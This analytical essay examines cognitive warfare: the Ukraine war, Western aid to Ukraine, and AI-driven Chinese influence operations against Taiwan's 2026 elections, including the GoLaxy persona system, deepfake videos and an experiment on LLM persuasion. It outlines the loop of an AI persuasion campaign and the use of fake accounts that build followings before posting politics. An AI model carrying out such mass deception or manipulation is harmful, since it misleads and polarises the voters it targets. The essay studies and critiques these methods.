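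The record of bombing is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. People in a bombed city usually know who bombed them, whereas propagandists can hide their identity and can persuade people as well as frighten them. Pape also makes an exception for disputes between nuclear powers, where even a small risk of escalation can produce concessions and the outcome depends on which side cares more. Beijing may well care more about Taiwan than Washington does, so messages that made Americans more afraid of nuclear war could work better than the bombing Douhet advocated.

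Bombers also mattered in ways that had little to do with Douhet's theory. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, raids on German railways helped cut the number of coal wagons loaded each day in the Ruhr from 21,400 at the beginning of 1944 to 9,000 by January 1945. The German war economy depended on that coal. If AI turns out like the bomber, it may greatly damage an enemy's ability to fight without breaking anyone's will.

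### Russia's information campaigns in 2014 and 2022

In July 2022, five months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Takagi tested the theory against the war. He began with Crimea in 2014, which he counts as a Russian success in the cognitive domain. Soldiers without insignia occupied the peninsula, President Putin denied that they were Russian, and Western media carried the denial within hours. The confusion discouraged foreign governments from interfering before Russia staged a referendum on annexation. Meanwhile, Russian media and paid internet commentators spread stories of Ukrainians persecuting Russian speakers.

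Takagi gives false stories too much credit for Russia's annexation of Crimea, where deception gained time for troops who were already there. In the RAND study *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues (2017) describe the annexation as a decisive and competent use of military force in highly favourable circumstances, and doubt that Russia could repeat it elsewhere. Cyberattacks also shut down telecommunications in Crimea and jammed the phones of Ukrainian officials, according to *From Georgia to Crimea* in the journal *per Concordiam*. One of Takagi's examples, false reporting about a massacre in Odesa, concerns events in May 2014, after Russia had annexed the peninsula.

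In 2022 Russia again claimed to be rescuing oppressed Russians. The claim worked at home, where spreading a different account could bring up to 15 years in prison, but it failed abroad. Takagi gives three main reasons:

1. **President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv.** His example helped keep Ukrainians united and won foreign support.
2. **The United States disclosed secret intelligence before the invasion.** By publicising Putin's decision to attack, it discredited the Russian story before Moscow could use it.
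3. **Ukraine's networks kept working.** American cyber forces and technology companies helped protect them, so Ukrainians could quickly show the world what was happening.

All three are plausible, but the size of the invasion is a simpler explanation. Putin could deny for a few weeks that some unmarked soldiers were his, but he couldn't deny columns of tanks driving towards a capital. Two cases are too few to separate this explanation from Takagi's reasons. The difference matters because China could also begin with something small and deniable.

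Zelensky's refusal to leave is also evidence about elite coercion, since he was in danger of being killed and did not give in. By contrast, President Ashraf Ghani had fled Afghanistan six months earlier as the Taliban reached Kabul, and Pape notes that the Afghan security forces deserted en masse rather than fight. A government's will can collapse quickly, but in this case an enemy army had reached the capital.

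Takagi found a parallel in cyberwarfare. Before the invasion, experts predicted a cyberattack on the power grid that would leave millions of Ukrainians without heat. Russian hackers disrupted government and military systems, including the KA-SAT satellite network, but this alone gave Russia no strategic advantage. He concluded that cyberattacks work best when they support operations on land, at sea and in the air.

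He reached the same conclusion about influence, writing that "Cognitive warfare alone cannot win wars." Ukrainians with drones and Javelin anti-tank missiles saved Kyiv, and good publicity could not recover their lost territory. In April, Takagi had left open whether AI would resemble the tank or the bomber. In July he came close to saying it would resemble the bomber, at least with present technology, and described cognitive warfare as one tool among many. He added that China could not subdue Taiwan solely through nuclear threats, a blockade, the killing of leaders, disinformation and cutting communications.

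The war in Ukraine can't support all of this. A blockade uses physical force, and Ukraine is a poor test of one because it receives weapons overland from its neighbours, which an island cannot do. Takagi acknowledges that Russia also lacked the technology Chinese theorists describe for influencing the brain. More importantly, Russia never tried to win by influence alone. Its failure shows that propaganda could not rescue a badly conducted invasion, but doesn't show whether propaganda could replace an invasion. Takagi was also judging from a single war, five months after it began.

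Crimea further complicates Takagi's conclusion. Russia used force to take it but did hardly any fighting, so Chinese officers who quote Sun Tzu on subduing the enemy without fighting could regard it as a success. Takagi's evidence counts against winning without an army, but a country might still win with an army that stands ready and rarely shoots.

### Western support since 2022

Takagi did not expect Ukraine's advantage in world opinion to be permanent. If the war went on for years, he wrote, Western support would probably wane as domestic politics took priority. He was right about the United States. According to Zaikova's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*, the US had given Ukraine an average of €17.3 billion a year in military aid but provided a single package of €0.4 billion in 2025. *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine*, from the Polish research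 institute PISM, dates the change in American policy to President Trump's return to office.

He was wrong about Europe, at least so far. The Kiel Institute, a German economic institute that tracks the aid, reported in *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026) that European military aid in 2025 was 67 percent above the 2022–2024 average, which kept total aid fairly stable. European institutions allocated nearly €11 billion more in May and June 2026, according to the institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026). But financial and humanitarian aid was well below the previous year's level, and European military aid still relied heavily on American weapons. Government totals can also overstate how much aid reaches Ukraine. Germany reports €100 billion in bilateral aid, but the Kiel Institute counts only €41.7 billion of that as aid that went to Ukraine.

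The American cut is the sort of result a cognitive campaign would aim for, because it removed weapons without anyone destroying them. But an election changed the policy, and we can't tell from these figures whether Russian messages had any part in that.

### How to tell a tank from a bomber

The most direct evidence for the "tank" comparison would be a large effect without physical force. For example, a government might drop an important policy, or an army unit might refuse to fight, after an influence campaign with no troops massing nearby. Views and shares of a post would not count. Even a success might be hard to recognise, since a leader who gave in would have reason to hide it. Historians still disagree about why Japan's leaders surrendered in 1945, even though they have diaries and cabinet records from the time.

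Military exercises are easier to watch. German officers in the 1920s took tanks seriously enough to practise with tractors. If PLA commanders took cognitive warfare as seriously, they would probably give influence units their own targets and deadlines, and adjust the landing force's next moves based on the results. If those units only broadcast slogans while the landing goes ahead as planned, influence is still a supporting activity. Exercises would show how much the PLA relies on the idea but not whether it works, because no exercise includes a real foreign public.

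The difficulty of countermeasures may be the most useful sign of whether AI resembles the tank or the bomber. According to the New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, the historian Lloyd Clark thinks the French could have seriously disrupted or even stopped the German advance if they had concentrated their tanks. They already had the tanks, but six weeks was too short to reorganise an army. In 2022 the American countermeasure was ready before the invasion, and its main drawback was probably the risk to intelligence sources. AI looks more like the bomber if early disclosure and protected networks keep working against AI-made propaganda, and more like the tank if officials have to verify every call and video they receive while an attacker can fake thousands of them for almost nothing.

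China's military purchases would show whether its leaders expect to take Taiwan without a battle. If they did, they could spend less on landing ships and missiles. In July 2022 Takagi predicted that China would keep investing in conventional forces and coordinate them more closely with cognitive warfare.

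## AI-driven influence operations against Taiwan and the allied response

Taiwan held local elections on 28 November 2026, and researchers, journalists and the government watched for Chinese interference. Their findings provide evidence about mass persuasion, the form of cognitive warfare that Takagi now thinks dominates PLA writing.

### The persuasion loop and its raw material

Mass persuasion with AI works as a loop:

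1. **Collect.** Software gathers posts, polls and personal records about a population.
2. **Sort.** It divides people into groups by what they fear, want or already believe.
3. **Write.** A language model drafts a different message for each group.
4. **Spread.** Fake accounts post the messages, often after months of harmless posts that win them followers.
5. **Measure.** Software tracks the reaction, and the operators repeat what worked.

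A campaign to convince Taiwanese that resistance is hopeless might show parents of conscripts stories about bad equipment and pensioners warnings about medicine running out in a blockade. People could do all this by hand, but AI makes the writing far cheaper. The last step, measuring the effect, is the weakest because software can count shares and replies but can't detect whether anyone has changed their mind. A campaign may therefore gradually get better at entertaining people without persuading them.

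In 2022 Takagi argued that China already had the data it needed for AI-enabled cognitive warfare. He listed confidential data on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, 383 million records from a hotel company, and sensitive data on more than 100,000 Navy personnel. But having the data does not prove that China uses it for persuasion. The only result Takagi reports is that China identified CIA agents abroad, which is ordinary counter-espionage. The files would also be of little help in Taiwan, because most of the people in them are not Taiwanese. Voters' recent posts probably reveal more about their worries than old hotel bookings do.

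### GoLaxy's documents

The best-documented Chinese system of this kind belongs to the company GoLaxy. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of Chinese PDFs, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The collection is nearly 400 pages long, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that, in the summary by Lawfare, an American website on national security law, collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, invented people who post as if they were real. The system's targets included Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's 2024 election.

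DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy also built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Such profiles could help in coercing elites, but lobbyists and embassies keep similar ones.

GoLaxy's documents are good evidence of what it built or hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of what it did. They can't show that any of it worked, since a firm seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate. The researchers saw signs that GoLaxy had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls the company.

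Private firms routinely take part in Chinese propaganda. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) traces the industry to the Party's belief that its own institutions could not control online debate without large-scale technology. Companies now supply tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda inside China, so a firm that targets Taiwan can adapt methods the Party first wanted for its own citizens.

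### What researchers saw before the vote

In October and November 2026, Vanderbilt researchers and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, looked for such methods in use, using a tool that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to tell human users from automated accounts. According to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times story, they found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities and gradually added messages favouring unification. Some posed as supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) while boosting pro-China accounts. Others spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then turned to politics on Threads, a text-based platform popular in Taiwan.

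People still did much of the work. The researchers called accounts that combined AI images with human writing "cyberborgs", and some accounts posted during office hours. They did not find the finely targeted messages that GoLaxy had explored, so they saw the writing and spreading steps in Taiwan but not the sorting step. Targeting is hard to detect from outside, though, because researchers can see a post without knowing which group its operators meant to reach.

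The BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, investigated deepfakes. They found a China-linked network that had published more than 500 fake videos against the DPP within a year, according to 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. The videos drew tens of millions of views, over half of them in the four months before the vote. The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. The evidence for the Chinese link was circumstantial but fairly good:

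- Some of the accounts had ties to a Chinese company that Taiwan's security services had already accused of influence operations.
- Supposedly Taiwanese users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China.
- Posting clustered in working hours.

One of the false stories claimed that President Lai Ching-te holds an American green card and would abandon Taiwan if fighting broke out. This story would matter more in a war than in a local election. Zelensky's decision to stay in Kyiv helped hold Ukraine together in 2022, so a campaign that convinced Taiwanese Lai would flee could do damage in the first hours of an invasion, before he could prove it wrong.

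### Large numbers and small audiences

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its top intelligence agency, told lawmakers in October that it had found more than 2.5 million false or disputed items of Chinese origin in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48 percent from 1.69 million a year earlier. The Bureau also said China was using AI to make videos and to study candidates' policies and polling data. Lee (2026) notes in *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* that Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwanese elections or spreading disinformation.

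The Bureau is a party to the dispute and has an interest in reporting a large number. Even a perfect count would measure how much was posted, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A "disputed" item may also be true. If a thousand fake accounts copy one post, the total could rise by a thousand even if nobody reads the copies, and with AI, copying takes almost no effort. The Bureau's figures also depend on where it looks. Facebook's share of the items jumped to nearly 70 percent, according to SETN's *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警*, which could mean that Chinese operators moved there or that Taiwanese officials watched it more closely.

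The number of accounts can be a poor measure of an influence campaign, as a disagreement between Taiwan and Meta, which owns Threads, shows. Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. One official described accounts that posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in fortune-telling, then attacked the government and said they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. Of 2,400 accounts that the government analysed, 74 percent gave their location as China, which would make it hard for them to pass as Taiwanese voters.

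Other accounts did find an audience. Taiwan reported that about 260 had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which attracted some 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, according to 曾 (2026), in *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯*. On 4 December, after the vote, Doublethink Lab reported on suspected China-linked Threads accounts that mostly criticised the DPP. Posts from 100 of them had drawn over 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That is more than one view per person in Taiwan, though the total includes repeat views and people who scrolled past.

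Two days later, the DPP's China affairs department listed AI videos and fake accounts among China's methods, but much of the interference it described needed no AI. It said Beijing had first worked quietly through subsidised trips and money, then put public pressure on candidates and their supporters, and spread negative stories online only towards the end. The DPP had just fought the election, so its account is partisan, but some of the alleged cases have reached the courts or prosecutors.

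The election results can't show whether any of this worked. The opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, won 11 of the 22 cities and counties, the DPP won 10 and an independent won one (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). Shen, whom Beijing had placed under sanctions and investigation, stayed in the race and lost with about 46 percent of the vote. Nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes, and voters were mostly concerned with local issues. The margin in Yunlin county was 173 votes, so even a tiny effect could have decided that race without being detectable in these figures.

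Experts interviewed for *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) said that disinformation can wear voters down and turn them against each other without helping a particular candidate, so changing votes may not be its main aim. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any sign of public discontent could be counted as a Chinese success.

### How far AI can shift opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and many then discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind. The researchers compared their later ratings with those of a control group. An average version of the treatment moved opinions by about 9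 points, and the most persuasive version by about 16. Over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The study also found that tailoring the argument to a participant's personal details added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. If these results hold in Taiwan, stolen files would do little to improve the messages, although data could still help operators choose whom to approach. A campaign that doesn't care about the truth would also have an advantage.

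Study participants are in a very different position from wartime targets, because they have agreed to take part, are paid for their attention and hear no reply from the other side. Most people who see a fake account on Threads give it a few seconds. In a war, they would also hear from their government, family and friends, and would have good reason to suspect a stranger who recommended surrender. Shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is also much easier than persuading them to give up their country.

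Some differences from the experiment favour the attacker. Frightened people search for news and pass on rumours, and a hostile state can contact them every day for months, which an ethics committee wouldn't let researchers do. The experiment therefore shows that conversational AI can change opinions under good conditions, but its effect size can't be used to predict the effect in Taiwan.

### Takagi's advice and what the allies did

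In April 2022 Takagi urged the United States and its allies to study intelligentized warfare more closely, and they have largely done so. Unlike the 2021 edition he had criticised, the Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power discussed cognitive domain operations as a mix of psychological warfare and cyber operations. The Pentagon judged that the PLA would probably use them to deter the United States from entering a conflict or to polarise a society.

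Takagi also wanted the allies to name the cognitive domain an operational domain, alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so that it would attract attention and money. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain in 2016 and space in 2019. It has since sponsored much research on cognitive warfare but has not added the cognitive domain to its five. Japan came closer to his advice in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, which promised a stronger response to information warfare in the cognitive domain and a new government structure to collect and analyse foreign disinformation.

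Third, Takagi recommended preparing for a wartime "battle of narratives". He expected China to call a war over Taiwan an internal matter and the United States to call it the defence of a democratic society, with each side seeking support abroad. He noted that research on Chinese and Russian influence had mostly covered peacetime. The United States has become less prepared for this contest. In the defence act for 2017, Congress gave the State Department's Global Engagement Center the job of countering foreign propaganda, but it let the centre's authority lapse in December 2024, and the department closed the successor office in April 2025. Critics accused the centre of encouraging the censorship of Americans, but a government that waits for a war to hire linguists and find trusted local voices will probably be too late.

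In July 2022, with the war in Ukraine in mind, Takagi added that cognitive operations should be part of physical ones. He suggested using the procedure armies already use to select targets, assign a weapon to each and check the result. For example, a staff that wanted to discourage a landing could plan a troop movement, the publication of photographs of it and a message to the enemy's commanders together. This seems the most practical of his proposals, because it needs no new domain and bases persuasion on real military action.

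He also concluded that a democracy's best weapons are accurate publicity and fast disclosure. Taiwan had some practice at this in November 2026, when Reuters, the BBC and the New York Times all published evidence of the campaign before or on polling day. This would be harder in a war. Lai could answer the green-card story by appearing on camera in Taipei, but viewers would need a way to tell the real video from a fake. They would also need an internet connection, and Taiwan depends heavily on undersea cables that China could cut.

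### The case against a cognitive domain

Cognition has no clear boundary as a domain of war, because every bombardment, blockade and troop movement affects what people think. A separate cognitive command would therefore either duplicate the work of other commands or handle only leaflets and social media. It would also go against Takagi's later advice to integrate cognitive and physical operations. In 2017, the American military instead made the use of information a basic task for every joint commander.

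Like the PLA's "cognition", the word "cognitive" in American writing already covers so much that a budget for it could pay for almost anything. *The “Ins” and “Outs” of Cognitive Warfare* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), for example, calls for "cognitive dominance" over China. Its recommendations, which are personal views and not US policy, include faster AI for command, stealth decoys, interfaces that extend soldiers' mental abilities, and training against enemy information operations.

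A more serious danger is that democracies will use these methods on their own people. Annett and Giordano want allies to make a lasting effort to "dominate narratives", but online messages meant for foreigners easily reach readers at home. In December 2022 the news agency Kyodo reported that Japan's defence ministry had begun researching how to use AI to steer public opinion through social media. The government denied the report, and the ministry has since promised never to spread disinformation or manipulate opinion.

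Defence carries a similar risk, because a democracy has to protect the minds of its own citizens. By 16 November, Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation, according to Chew. A senior officer told a reporter that it was hard to determine whether the material came from China. Lee reports that Chinese state media also amplify real Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including politicians linked to the Kuomintang. An army ordered to defend the cognitive domain would have to decide whether to treat an opposition politician's speech as an enemy operation once Beijing repeats it.

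The best argument for treating cognition as a military domain is that armies rarely spend money on things without a name or a commander. Cyberspace once had this problem. But an army can study foreign propaganda and train its troops to recognise it without taking charge of public debate. Civilian agencies, journalists and independent researchers can do most of the other work of countering it. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a government to exaggerate. When Taiwanese officials presented thousands of Threads accounts as a campaign to sway the election, Meta replied that the accounts had hardly any followers.
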